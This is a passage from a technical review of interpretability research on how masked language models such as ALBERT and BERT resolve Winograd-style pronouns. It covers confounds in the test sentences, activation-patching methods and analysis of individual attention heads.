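An algorithm called AFLITE then removed sentences with less obvious clues. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the sentences, which they then discarded, and used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into a vector. They trained 64 linear classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen vectors, and had each one predict the right answers for the rest. A sentence became a candidate for removal if the classifiers got it right at least 75% of the time. The algorithm removed the 500 most predictable candidates, trained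 new classifiers and repeated this until there were fewer than 500 candidates. This left 12,282 sentences.

This filter removes sentences that a classifier can solve from RoBERTa vectors. These vectors represent the whole sentence, although Yamakoshi and colleagues describe the classifier as using the context word's vector alone. One of the removed pairs is about a monkey that loves playing with balls and ignores blocks because it finds them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. The clue is that a positive word goes with the thing the monkey likes, which depends on more than the context word. A sentence could also survive the filter even though its context word fits one candidate much better than the other.

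Sakaguchi and colleagues have some direct evidence against simple association. When they trained BERT and RoBERTa on only the words around the blank, the models scored 51.9% and 50.0% on the filtered test set, where chance is 50%.

Sakaguchi and colleagues' filter removed sentences whose answers were easy to predict from RoBERTa's vectors, so the remaining sentences may be unusually hard for RoBERTa. This could explain part of ALBERT-xxlarge's lead over RoBERTa-large in the context-only condition.

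It also often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, which is why so few intact pairs remained. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), many of the surviving sentences don't meet the original criteria for a Winograd pair. Checking 200 pairs by hand is feasible, but the only pairs Yamakoshi and colleagues mention removing at that stage are those in which they couldn't change a candidate's number.

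### Checking for word association

The four conditions can't rule out word association, so Yamakoshi and colleagues tested for it separately by comparing the input vectors of the context word and the candidates. That comparison resolves only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT-xxlarge gets right.

The smaller models, BERT-base and BERT-large, resolve no more pairs than matching word vectors, a method that ignores the rest of the sentence and resolves 31 or 33 of the 200 pairs. This doesn't mean that BERT uses the same method, and Yamakoshi and colleagues report no overlap for it.

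Similarity between input vectors is also a poor measure of the associations that matter here. Words tend to have similar vectors if they can fill similar gaps, so "tasty" is likely to be closer to "delicious" than to "pie". A model can still associate "tasty" with "pie" when their input vectors are dissimilar, because the weights of later layers can encode the association.

A more direct measure is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

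$$\mathrm{pmi}(c, x) = \log \frac{P(c, x)}{P(c)\,P(x)}$$

Here $c$ is a candidate and $x$ the context word. Abdou and colleagues computed this from BERT's training text and always chose the candidate with the higher value. This method got 54.4% of single Challenge sentences right, compared with 61.8% for BERT-large. The word counts did almost as well as the language models on the sentences that earlier researchers had marked as associative, but were at chance on the others. The same count on the 200 pairs would be a better check than vector similarity.

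In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) judged 13.5% of the Winograd Schema Challenge to be associative. The largest GPT-2 model they tested got up to 91.9% of the associative sentences right but only 65.7% of the others.

### Confounds and the sentences that would remove them

Yamakoshi and colleagues discuss only one of the problems below, word association. The control sentences are suggestions, and as far as the published study shows, nobody has tested them on these models.

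The type of cue is confounded with distance. In every item, the verb is right next to the mask and the context word is farther away. The context word comes right after the verb in the Paul and George pair, but it is the seventh word after the mask in the pair where Andrea "was able to spot the landing strip" or "the landing gear". If the verb's number reaches the mask in fewer steps than the context word does, that might be because agreement takes a shorter route, or because nearby words in general take one.

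One remedy is to move the verb away from the mask, as in "They tried to call George but ____, as far as anyone knows, weren't ____". Another is to move the context word next to the mask, as in "I poured water from the bottle into the cup and then picked up the empty ____", with "full" replacing "empty" in the partner sentence. The difference between the two routes should remain after both changes if it comes from the type of cue. If it comes from distance, the results for a distant verb should become more like those for a context word, and the results for an adjacent context word more like those for a verb.

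A second problem is that the syntax-only condition may not require the model to choose an antecedent. "Weren't" makes every plural word more likely at the mask, including words that aren't in the sentence. The researcher compares only "They" and "George", so the preference moves in the right direction even if the model doesn't use the first half of the sentence. This could explain why nearly every model has a weak score close to 100% in this condition.

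An experimenter could measure how much of the effect comes only from a word's fit with the verb by comparing the probabilities of "They" and "George" in a sentence that mentions neither candidate, such as "It rained all day, but ____ weren't ____". Let $\Delta$ be the change in the logarithm of their ratio when "wasn't" replaces "weren't" in the original sentence, and $\Delta_0$ the same change in the sentence about rain. The difference $\Delta - \Delta_0$ is the part that depends on having mentioned the candidates. If it is close to zero, the condition measures only whether a word fits the verb, not how the model finds a referent.

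"Wasn't" and "weren't" may not be equally strong cues. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) found that an LSTM, an older type of network, treats the singular as the default when it predicts a verb and needs explicit evidence for a plural. This may not carry over to a masked language model that predicts a noun, but if it does, averaging over both sentences of a pair would hide it. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal it. Varying the number of the other candidate, as in "Paul tried to call the twins but ____ wasn't ____", would also keep the plural candidate from always being in the same place within an item.

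A more basic limitation of the synonym condition is that it probably can't distinguish word association from a situation model. A language model that picks the bottle because "empty" goes with bottles will probably pick it for "emptied" too. Swapping synonyms should therefore have no effect whether the language model uses only word association or has a situation model. The null result in ALBERT-xxlarge shows that exchanging one word for another isn't enough to change the answer, but it isn't evidence against association.

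Trichelair and colleagues controlled for this better by exchanging the two candidates, which keeps all the words but reverses the answer. In the exchanged sentence "I poured water from the cup into the bottle until the ____ was empty", the answer is the cup, but a model that associates "empty" with bottles will still choose the bottle. About 47% of the Challenge sentences allow such an exchange. On these sentences, the largest GPT-2 model's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8% after the exchange, and its answer changed, as it should, in only 63% of cases.

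Exchanging the candidates doesn't remove every shortcut, because a model might have learned that "empty" goes with whichever container comes first. "I topped up the cup from the bottle until the ____ was empty" would test for that, since it reverses the order of the nouns but keeps their roles the same. Position does affect these models. When Abdou and colleagues hid the context word, BERT-large chose the second candidate 25 to 30 percentage points more often than the first.

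To deal with the changed candidates, an experimenter could keep "They" and George and use a verb form that fits both, as in "They tried to call George but ____ had been unsuccessful" and the same sentence ending in "unavailable". This context-only pair has the same candidates as the syntax-only and combined versions. If a model behaves differently on it than on the original pair with Paul, the difference comes from the candidates.

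Finally, no condition sets the two cues against each other, although other datasets do this with different cues. Exchanging the verbs in the combined sentences would produce the missing cases:

| | "successful" favours "They" | "available" favours George |
|---|---|---|
| **"weren't" favours "They"** | combined condition | conflict |
| **"wasn't" favours George** | conflict | combined condition |

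"They tried to call George but ____ wasn't successful" is a strange sentence, but that is unavoidable if the cues disagree. With all four versions, it is possible to separate the strengths of the two cues. Let $\ell$ be the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "They" to that of George. Let $V$ be the average change in $\ell$ when "weren't" replaces "wasn't", and $C$ the average change when "successful" replaces "available". Then

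$$\ell(\text{weren't, successful}) - \ell(\text{wasn't, available}) = V + C$$

$$\ell(\text{weren't, available}) - \ell(\text{wasn't, successful}) = V - C$$

The combined condition gives only the sum of the verb's effect, $V$, and the context word's effect, $C$. A model that responds strongly to the verb and not at all to the context word could have the same sum as a model that responds to both. Including the two conflict sentences also gives the difference, $V - C$, which is enough to find both $V$ and $C$. If $V - C$ is positive, the verb has the stronger effect.

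### Agreement in sentences without meaning

The syntax-only condition removes the context word, but the reader still knows that someone tried to call George. A more drastic way to isolate grammar is to use sentences that describe no sensible situation. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) developed this test in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* for LSTMs, which read a sentence from left to right. A network that completes "dogs in the neighbourhood often" with "bark" may have identified the plural subject, or it may have relied only on the association of barking with dogs rather than neighbourhoods.

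To remove such hints, Gulordava and colleagues replaced each content word in sentences from grammatically annotated collections with a random word of the same part of speech and form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The network had to give "finds" a higher probability than "find". At least three words separated the verb from the word it had to agree with, because if they are adjacent, a network can succeed just by learning that plural nouns and plural verbs often occur side by side. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

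| | Ordinary sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, English | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| LSTM, Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| LSTM, Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 |
| LSTM, Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 |
| People, Italian | 94.5 | 88.4 |

The LSTMs' accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points on nonsense sentences, where meaning could not help them, but stayed well above chance. In Italian, people's accuracy fell about as much as the network's. The English figures are the least certain because they come from only 41 original sentences and their nonsense versions.

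In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) gave BERT the English nonsense sentences with the verb hidden. BERT-base chose the right form in 83% of 383 cases and BERT-large in 80%. Unlike the LSTM, BERT can also read the words after the verb, so the comparison isn't exact. The harder cases contain an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. With one attractor, BERT-base still got 81% right.

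In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) reached a much less favourable conclusion about the same model. They generated 10,000 nonsense sentences from nine fixed templates. BERT-base did well when nothing came between subject and verb, but its accuracy fell close to chance on sentences with an attractor, such as "The gift in the origins reflects". It did far better on meaningful sentences with the same structure.

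The small number of cases in Goldberg's test can't explain the disagreement. He had 63 sentences with one attractor, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the gap is around 30. The sentences themselves must differ in some important way. Gulordava and colleagues kept words like "these" and "they", which often show number, and a bidirectional model can use such cues anywhere in the sentence. The short templates contain very few of them. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) raises this problem for BERT in general, since hiding one word of an agreeing pair leaves other number cues in place.

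Lasri and colleagues also replaced one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. Replacing words close to the verb generally hurt agreement most, even when those words belonged to a different clause and had no bearing on the verb's number. Replacing the subject itself made little difference in sentences with an attractor. BERT-base evidently relies heavily on nearby words for agreement, which makes the distance confound in the pronoun experiments harder to dismiss. The high syntax-only scores also come from an easy arrangement, with the verb right beside the mask, so they don't show that a model could follow agreement across a longer stretch of text.

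Meaning also affects how people handle agreement. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, asked 270 people to choose between sentences such as "The admissions sing" and "The admissions sings", and compared their answers with BERT-base's. People and BERT both made more errors on nonsense sentences than on meaningful ones, and they tended to have trouble with the same structures. Differences in human accuracy between structures accounted for about 65% of the variation in BERT's accuracy on nonsense sentences. Attractors reduced BERT's accuracy more than people's. Unlike BERT, people also had trouble with complicated nonsense sentences that contained no attractor.

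More recent work has applied similar tests to larger models. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the neurons that matter for grammar in meaningless "Jabberwocky" sentences overlap considerably with those that matter in ordinary English. This is some evidence that nonsense sentences don't simply push a model into unusual behaviour. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), an attractor still lowered the surprisal of an ungrammatical plural verb after a singular subject by 2.4 bits in decoder-only models, making the verb about five times as probable.

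These experiments hide a verb and provide its subject, whereas the syntax-only condition hides the subject and provides the verb, so their scores don't apply to it directly, but their method can. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic version that shuffles words within narrow grammatical categories, so it swaps singular nouns only with other singular nouns. Applied to the verb in the Paul and George item, it might give "They hoped to pour George but ____ weren't ____", with "wasn't" in the partner sentence. The number cue is the same, but there is no longer a phone call to represent. If information about the verb's number reached the mask by the same route in this sentence, that would be better evidence than the syntax-only condition can provide that the route doesn't depend on the described situation.

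## Swapping representations layer by layer

The four conditions control which cue a sentence contains, but a model's answers don't show where in the network the cue travels. An experimenter can trace it with an interchange intervention, which many interpretability researchers call activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) adapts this method for non-experts and describes an experiment as two prompts and three runs of the model.

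### One swap, step by step

Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether the word "call" in the Paul and George pair carries anything that matters at layer 7.

1. Run the model on the sentence that ends in "successful" and record its preference between Paul and George at the mask.
2. Run it on the sentence that ends in "available" and save the running vector at "call" at layer 7.
3. Run the "successful" sentence again, overwrite the vector at "call" at layer 7 with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish as usual.
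4. Compare the new preference with the one from the first run.

The word "call" is in both sentences, so its two vectors start out identical. By layer 7 they may differ, because attention may have added information from "successful" or "available". If the swap moves the preference towards George, the vector at "call" carried some of that difference and later layers used it. The experimenter repeats the swap for every position and layer, in both directions, which makes 144 swaps each way for 12 tokens and 12 layers. The demo that Yamakoshi and colleagues host on Hugging Face runs both sentences together and exchanges vectors between them, so each swap covers both directions.

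The replacement vector comes from a real sentence that differs in one word. Another variant adds random noise to the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and found that the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur in training, and they recommend matched sentences. They tested only decoder-only models.

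Some results of a full sweep follow from the architecture. Before the first layer, the two sentences differ only at the context word, so swapping its vector turns one sentence into the other, and a swap anywhere else exchanges identical vectors. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the vector at the mask, so a swap there transfers the whole answer and a swap elsewhere does nothing. In any model that responds to the context word, the effect must therefore move from the context word to the mask. The sweep can show only at which layers it moves and which other positions carry it on the way.

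### The odds ratio

Yamakoshi and colleagues measure the effect of a swap by how much it changes the model's relative preference for the correct candidate. The measure is an odds ratio:

$$E = \frac{y_{pre}}{y_{post}}$$

$y_{pre}$ is the ratio $r_A$ from the strict and weak scores, and $y_{post}$ is the same ratio after the swap. Suppose the model gives Paul a probability of 0.30 and George 0.10 in the "successful" sentence, and after a swap gives Paul 0.12 and George 0.24. Then $y_{pre}$ is 3, $y_{post}$ is 0.5, $E$ is 6 and $\ln E$ is 1.79. A swap that changes nothing has $E = 1$ and $\ln E = 0$. A negative logarithm means that the swap made the correct answer more likely, so the original vector favoured the wrong one. Yamakoshi and colleagues average the effects of the two directions.

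If a swap transfers the whole answer, $y_{post}$ equals $r_B$, the ratio in the partner sentence, and

$$\ln E = \ln r_A - \ln r_B$$

This is positive exactly when the pair passes the weak test. If the untouched "available" sentence gives Paul 0.08 and George 0.32, the full effect is $\ln(3/0.25) = 2.48$, and the swap in the example transfers 72% of it. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, divide by the full effect in this way. Yamakoshi and colleagues don't, so pairs with a large gap between their two sentences count for more in the averages. One condition's curve may therefore be higher only because its cue is stronger.

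The odds ratio ignores the absolute probabilities of the two candidates. If every probability in the example were 100,000 times smaller, $E$ would still be 6, though the model would assign nearly all its probability to other words. This could easily happen here, since the likeliest word in "but ____ wasn't successful" is probably "he" and not a name. Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that noise in such small probabilities could distort their results, but prefer the odds ratio because it has no ceiling or floor.

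The demo uses the average change in the candidates' probabilities instead, which has the opposite weakness. It gives 0.16 for the swap in the example and practically zero for the version with tiny probabilities. The choice can change which positions look important. When Zhang and Nanda swapped feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL, the last token of a landmark's name had 4.33 times the effect of its middle tokens if they measured probability, and 1.22 times if they measured the logit difference. (Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. For single-token candidates, the logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio used here.)

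Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other measures but warn that damage to the model can look like an effect. If a swap disrupts the model so that it gives Paul and George 0.05 each, $E$ is 3 and $\ln E$ is 1.10, even though no information about George's availability has reached the mask. It would help to check each candidate's probability separately and to see whether the preference switches to the other candidate or only weakens.

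### ALBERT-xxlarge when the context word is the only cue

The main results come from the pairs that ALBERT-xxlarge gets strictly right in both the context-only and the syntax-only conditions. The statistical tests have 57 degrees of freedom, so there are 58 such pairs. The layers run from 0 to 11. A swap at layer 11 must come before that layer's attention step, because after it only a swap at the mask position could affect the prediction.

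In the context-only condition, swapping the context word's representation in the early layers switches the model's prediction. Yamakoshi and colleagues call this a sanity check, and the result was almost certain because the pairs were selected for correct answers. The effect begins to fade around layer 9. Effects at the mask become significant at layer 6, at other words at layer 7, and at the candidates at layer 9. So the difference between "successful" and "available" stays mostly at the context word for the first half of the network, then spreads to other positions.

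At layer 11, swapping the vectors at the candidates, "Paul" and "George", still has a larger effect than swapping the vector at the mask. Only one attention step remains, so much of the answer must reach the mask in the last layer. This is the clearest support for the long route expected from a situation model, because it shows that the candidates' vectors contain information about the context word and that the model's final choice depends on it.

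The path the difference takes to the candidates is less certain. In an example sentence that Yamakoshi and colleagues show, swaps have early effects within "tried to call" and at a comma, but the location of these effects varies from sentence to sentence. They found no systematic effects at final full stops or at the special tokens that mark the start and end of the input. They suggest that the comma may be a neutral place to collect information about a phrase.

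Work on decoder-only models gives this idea mixed support. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on short logic problems and erased the vectors at some tokens. In GPT-2, the full stops and question marks were necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of the twelve layers. The same was true in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in none of Gemma's. Whether punctuation collects information therefore seems to depend on the model. In a decoder-only model, punctuation can collect information only from earlier tokens, whereas the comma in the ALBERT example comes before the context word.

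### Do other words come before the mask?

Yamakoshi and colleagues later say that in the context-only result, effects at the rest of the sentence "preceded contextualization of the mask". This contradicts the onset layers they report, where effects begin at layer 6 for the mask and layer 7 for the other words. The two numbers may be in the wrong order, or the statement may refer to when the effects become large rather than when they become significant. The example sentence fits the statement, with early effects at "tried to call", but a single example can't establish the average order.

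The onset layers are weak evidence for either order. An effect that reaches significance at layer 6 is not necessarily larger than one that reaches it at layer 7, and they report no direct comparison between the mask and the other words at layer 6. Averaging can also understate the effect at the other words. Each sentence has one mask but many other words, and if only two of ten words carry the information, the average over all ten is a fifth of the effect at those two. A better comparison would use the most affected word in each sentence, chosen on one half of the data and measured on the other so that the choice doesn't inflate the result.

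Some information from the context word may therefore reach the mask directly. That would complicate the account in which the difference collects at other words, then moves to the candidates, and reaches the mask last. It wouldn't remove the evidence from layer 11, where the candidates matter more than the mask.

### When the verb's number is a cue

In the syntax-only condition, the mask has the dominant effect from about layer 7. In the example sentence, the effects are much weaker everywhere except at the verb and the mask, which fits the short route that agreement should take. The transfer doesn't start especially early, even though "weren't" is right next to the mask and a single attention step could have carried its number there in layer 0. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so the attention head that eventually moves this information was available from the beginning. The running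 vectors must change in some way before the head picks up the information.

The context-only effect at the mask begins at layer 6, and the syntax-only effect there dominates from about layer 7, so the two conditions differ more in what happens at the other positions than in when the mask starts to matter. In the last layers, the candidates carry more of the context word's effect than the mask does, while the mask carries most of the verb's effect. Some of this difference could arise because the verb is next to the mask, rather than from the type of cue.

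In the combined condition, the mask dominates from the same layer as in the syntax-only condition. The combined sentences have no second gap, so the odd form of the syntax-only sentences can't be the reason for the short route. Yamakoshi and colleagues report this result in one sentence and don't show the curves, so it's unclear whether the longer route through the candidates is still active. A swap at the mask exchanges everything that has arrived there from both cues, so the mask could dominate even if the candidates were still receiving information from the context word.

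### The synonym result

Swaps between synonym sentences had no significant effect at any layer of ALBERT-xxlarge, but how much this shows depends on a detail of the calculation. The formula that Yamakoshi and colleagues use assumes that the two sentences have different correct answers, and it leaves open which candidate goes on top when the answer is the same. Suppose the correct candidate goes on top in both, and let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the logarithms of the model's preference for it. Swapping the context word before the first layer then has these effects in the two directions:

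$$\ell_1 - \ell_2 \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_2 - \ell_1$$

Their average is always zero, however strongly the model responds to the change of synonym. General damage would still show up, because it weakens the correct preference in both directions. If the other candidate goes on top in the second sentence, damage cancels out and the difference between the synonyms remains. Even then, that difference may be positive in some pairs and negative in others, and so disappear from the overall average. Reporting the average size of the effects regardless of sign, or each direction separately, would settle the matter.

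### What a swap can establish

A swap detects only differences between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of prompts about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden led. Swapping between them finds the parts of a model that handle the two leaders, but not the parts that make the answer a country, since these work identically in both runs. Similarly, if the vector at "tried to call" were the same in both sentences, the swap would not reveal ALBERT's use of it, even if ALBERT relied on it heavily.

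Swapping a representation also doesn't show where its information goes next. A changed vector at "call" can affect the mask directly, or it can affect "Paul" and "George", which then affect the mask. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), which studies pronoun choice in the decoder-only models Qwen3 and GPT-2, adds path patching for this reason. Path patching restores everything downstream of the changed component to its original state, so that only the component's direct effect remains. Applying it to ALBERT's layers would test whether information passes from the other words to the candidates, which the order of the effects only suggests.

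The effects at different positions don't have to add up to the total effect, either. If the mask and a comma both encode the answer, swapping one may have little effect because the other is still intact. A small effect at the candidates therefore doesn't mean that they carry no information. And if two positions matter only in combination, swapping either can have a large effect, so adding the two effects counts the same influence twice.

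A stronger use of interchange interventions starts with a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then the third. For the input 1, 3, 5 the intermediate sum is 4, and for 4, 5, 6 it is 9. If one part of the network stores this sum, copying that part from the second run into the first should produce 9 + 5 = 14, an answer that neither run gave by itself. Getting 14 is good evidence that the copied part represents the sum of the first two numbers.

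The swaps in ALBERT have no comparable prediction. The preference can move towards the other candidate or stay put, and a movement shows where the relevant information is but not what it represents. The vector at "Paul" might encode that Paul's call failed, or only that "Paul" goes well with "successful". A stronger test for a situation model would need to specify an intermediate fact, such as who made the call, and predict what the model should answer when only that fact changes.

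In the published abstract, Yamakoshi and colleagues write cautiously that situation models "may be constructed" through the pathway they found. An earlier version says "are constructed".

### The other models

Yamakoshi and colleagues repeated the layer-wise swaps on all eight masked language models. Information flows from the context word to the mask in all of them, but the architecture guarantees this for any model that responds to the context word, so we learn little from it about how the models work. The flow through the candidates and other words is more informative, and only four models show it. The table lists this result with each model's layout and the number of pairs the model resolves in the context-only condition.

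| Model | Layers | Numbers in each running vector | Pairs resolved | Flow through candidates and other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 22 | no |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 31 | no |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 768 | 17 | no |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 1,024 | 25 | yes |
| ALBERT-base | 12 | 768 | 25 | no |
| ALBERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 29 | yes |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 24 | 2,048 | 37 | yes |
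| ALBERT-xxlarge | 12 | 4,096 | 63 | yes |

Yamakoshi and colleagues describe the four as the larger models, which isn't true by parameter count. ALBERT-large has 18 million parameters and BERT-large has 334 million, according to Lan and colleagues. The length of the running vector fits the results better, since every model whose vector has at least 1,024 numbers shows the longer route, except BERT-large. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have the same layout but differ in training, so layout can't be the whole explanation. One model of each kind isn't enough to tell which difference in training matters.

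Models with the longer route aren't better at resolving pronouns either. BERT-large resolves more pairs than RoBERTa-large or ALBERT-large, but it is the only one of the three without the route. ALBERT-large has the route, yet its score of 57% is within the range of chance. Information from the context word can evidently reach the candidates even in a model that can barely use it to resolve the pronoun, so the route by itself is poor evidence of a situation model.

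Information also flows from a cue to the answer position in newer models. Bhattacharyya and Wein studied sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was able to pass" and "John studied hard, yet he was unable to pass" in instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They asked the model to choose between "able" and "unable". Swapping the vector at "so" or "yet" in the early to middle layers changed the answer, and in Llama, swapping the last token's vector flipped it around layer 15 of 32. They swapped vectors only at these two positions, so the results don't show whether the information passed through other words on the way.

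### What this means for BERT

Neither size of BERT shows the longer route. This could be a lack of data, since BERT-base resolves only 22 pairs. But 22 pairs aren't nothing. At layer 9, the effect at ALBERT's candidates has a $t$ value of 6.1 with 58 pairs. An equally large and consistent effect in 22 pairs would have a value of about

$$6.1 \times \sqrt{22/58} \approx 3.8$$

That would normally be clear evidence, although it might narrowly fail a strict correction for testing many layers and positions. With only 22 pairs, a weaker version of the same effect in BERT-base could have gone undetected, but an effect as strong as ALBERT's would probably have been visible.

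BERT could also be doing more than word association if information passes directly from the context word to the mask. At the mask, it could combine "successful" with information from "tried to call" and the two names. The vectors at those words would be the same in both sentences, so swapping them would have no effect even if BERT needed them. The swaps therefore don't support a situation model in BERT, but they don't show that it ignores the rest of the sentence.

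Some correlational evidence suggests that BERT's vectors contain information about which candidate a pronoun refers to. In *(Where) do LLMs learn cross-linguistic pronoun biases?*, Schulz used 16 ambiguous constructions such as "The pilot saw the engineer before he went home", in English for BERT and in French for CamemBERT, a related model. At each of the 12 layers, Schulz measured whether the pronoun's vector was more similar to the subject's or the object's, and compared the results with people's choices of referent. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.75 in layers 9 to 11 and close to zero in the last layer.

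People choose the object more often in French than in English, so part of the correlation may come from an overall difference between the two models rather than from a match with human choices on individual sentences. Similarity between vectors also doesn't show that the model uses that similarity. The last layer, which feeds the prediction, no longer matches human choices at all.

### Fifty-eight pairs out of 200

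ALBERT-xxlarge resolves 63 pairs in the context-only condition but fails the syntax-only versions of five, which leaves 58 pairs, or 29% of the set. Using the same pairs in both conditions makes the comparison fairer, because the two routes are compared on sentences about the same situations. But the layer-wise results then describe how ALBERT-xxlarge behaves when it succeeds, on pairs that may be unusually easy for it.

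Selecting only correct pairs guarantees part of the pattern, because a strictly correct pair always has a positive full effect. An average over all 200 pairs would also include the 37 in which the context word moves the preference in the wrong direction. Some of the 58 selected pairs may also be correct by chance.

The selection also can't show that the model answers correctly because of the route through the candidates. For that, the route would have to be weaker or absent when the model fails. Yamakoshi and colleagues have some relevant results. They divided the unresolved pairs into five groups by the model's preferences in the two sentences, and they report that the effects are similar in the 100 pairs that pass only the weak test.

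If ALBERT-xxlarge processes those 100 pairs the same way as the 58, it probably fails on them because it favours one candidate too strongly from the start or because the context word has too little influence, not because the information takes a different route. The route would then be more general than the 58 pairs alone suggest, but it would explain less about why ALBERT-xxlarge gets a particular pair right.

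## Which attention heads carry each cue

Swapping running vectors shows where the difference between two sentences is, but not how it got there. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the next step is to find which of ALBERT-xxlarge's 64 heads move the context word's information and whether the same heads move the verb's number.

### Earlier readings of BERT's attention

Researchers first used attention weights to look for heads that resolve pronouns. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) took the word that each of BERT-base's 144 heads attended to most from a pronoun as that head's choice of antecedent. On a standard set of annotated documents, one head in layer 5 chose a correct antecedent for 64% of pronouns. Always choosing the nearest mention got 29%, choosing an earlier mention with the same main word got 47%, and a simple rule-based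 system got 70%. An earlier "he" counted as a correct antecedent for a later one, so the head didn't always have to find a name.

Klein and Nabi (2019), in *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, combined all 144 heads. For each head, they compared the attention weights between the pronoun and the two candidates and kept only the larger one. They added up each candidate's remaining weights and chose the candidate with the higher total. This method was correct on 60.3% of the 273 Winograd Schema Challenge sentences. On a set of 60 other pronoun problems, it scored 68.3%, one question more than the best earlier system (66.7%).

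These results are correlational, and a large attention weight may have no effect on the prediction. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, and that small changes to this attention barely affect BERT's output. They suspect that a head attends to the separator when the head's usual function doesn't apply. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of early work on BERT, warns against treating visualizations of attention as definitive evidence. Experimenters have to change what a head does to find out whether it affects the prediction.

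### Swapping one part of a head

Yamakoshi and colleagues swap a head's query, key, value and output vectors separately. They call the output the transformation vector. At position $i$ it is $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, the sum of the value vectors from all positions, weighted by attention. Swapping it replaces the head's entire contribution to that position.

Swapping the value at the context word is more selective. If $c$ is the context word's position and $v'_c$ its value in the partner sentence, the head's output at position $i$ changes by

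$$a_{ic}\,(v'_c - v_c)$$

Swapping a value leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it tests what information the head takes from the context word rather than which words the head attends to. Swapping a query or a key tests the latter. A new query at the mask changes which words the mask attends to, and a new key at "Paul" changes how much every position attends to "Paul".

Yamakoshi and colleagues "loosely" describe a head as going from the context word to the candidates if swapping its value at "successful" changes the prediction about as much as swapping its output at "Paul" and "George". The changed value reaches every position that attends to "successful", not just the candidates, so effects of similar size suggest that the information takes this path but don't prove it.

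### The path from the context word to the mask

Yamakoshi and colleagues single out five heads in the context-only condition, using the same 58 pairs as for the layer-wise results.

| Head | What they swapped | Layer | $t$ | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | value at the context word | 6 | 4.9 | moves information to other words |
| 8 | value at the context word | 10 | 6.1 | moves information to other words |
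| 45 | output at the candidates | 8 | 6.9 | brings information to the candidates |
| 53 | output at the candidates | 11 | 7.1 | brings information to the candidates |
| 60 | key at the candidates | 11 | 8.0 | directs the mask to one candidate |

On this account, heads 8 and 11 copy information from "successful" or "available" to words elsewhere in the sentence. Heads 45 and 53 then bring that information to "Paul" and "George". In the last layer, head 60 makes the mask attend more to one of the two names.

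Some of these layers fit the earlier results well, because whatever a head adds in one layer is in the running vector that enters the next. Head 11 acts at layer 6, and swaps at the other words start to matter at layer 7. Head 45 acts at layer 8, and swaps at the candidates start to matter at layer 9.

Head 8's place in the order is less clear. At layer 10, it acts too late to provide input to head 45 at layer 8. It may also act earlier, since in one example sentence its output at the comma matters around layer 8, but the average result doesn't establish which head acts first.

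The layer given for head 53 can't be right. No attention step follows a head's output in the last layer, so changing that output at "Paul" can't affect the mask, and the effect should be exactly zero. The effect may belong to layer 10 or to a different position.

The evidence for head 60 is the clearest, for the same reason. A changed key at "Paul" in the last layer can affect the prediction only by changing how much the mask attends to "Paul". So the candidates' vectors must already differ between the two sentences in a way that redirects the mask's attention. Clark and colleagues found a head in BERT that appeared to do something similar, attending from a pronoun to its antecedent, but for head 60 there is causal evidence that the attention affects the prediction.

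The links between the heads remain untested, because no swap shows that head 45 passes on what head 11 delivered. An experimenter could swap head 11's output while holding head 45's output fixed. If head 11 works through head 45, most of the swap's effect should disappear.

### How many heads matter

Swapping the output has a significant effect for 23 of the 64 heads, in at least one layer and at one kind of position, at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests. Of these, 15 remain significant at 1%, 13 at 0.5% and 11 at 0.1%. Yamakoshi and colleagues call this a relatively small circuit, but the number of heads depends on the threshold and on how many sentences they used. More pairs would probably reveal more heads with small effects.

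The correction has to be strict because 64 heads, 12 layers and five kinds of position give 3,840 tests for each component. If it covers all of them, a $t$ value must exceed about 4.8 to be significant at the 5% level, so head 11 only just passes.

ALBERT's shared weights also affect the count. Each head in ALBERT-xxlarge works in all 12 layers, so its 64 heads amount to 768 places where a head could matter. Each of BERT-base's 144 heads works in only one layer. The count of 23 of 64 therefore can't be compared with head counts in BERT or GPT-2.

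### The same head with a different cue

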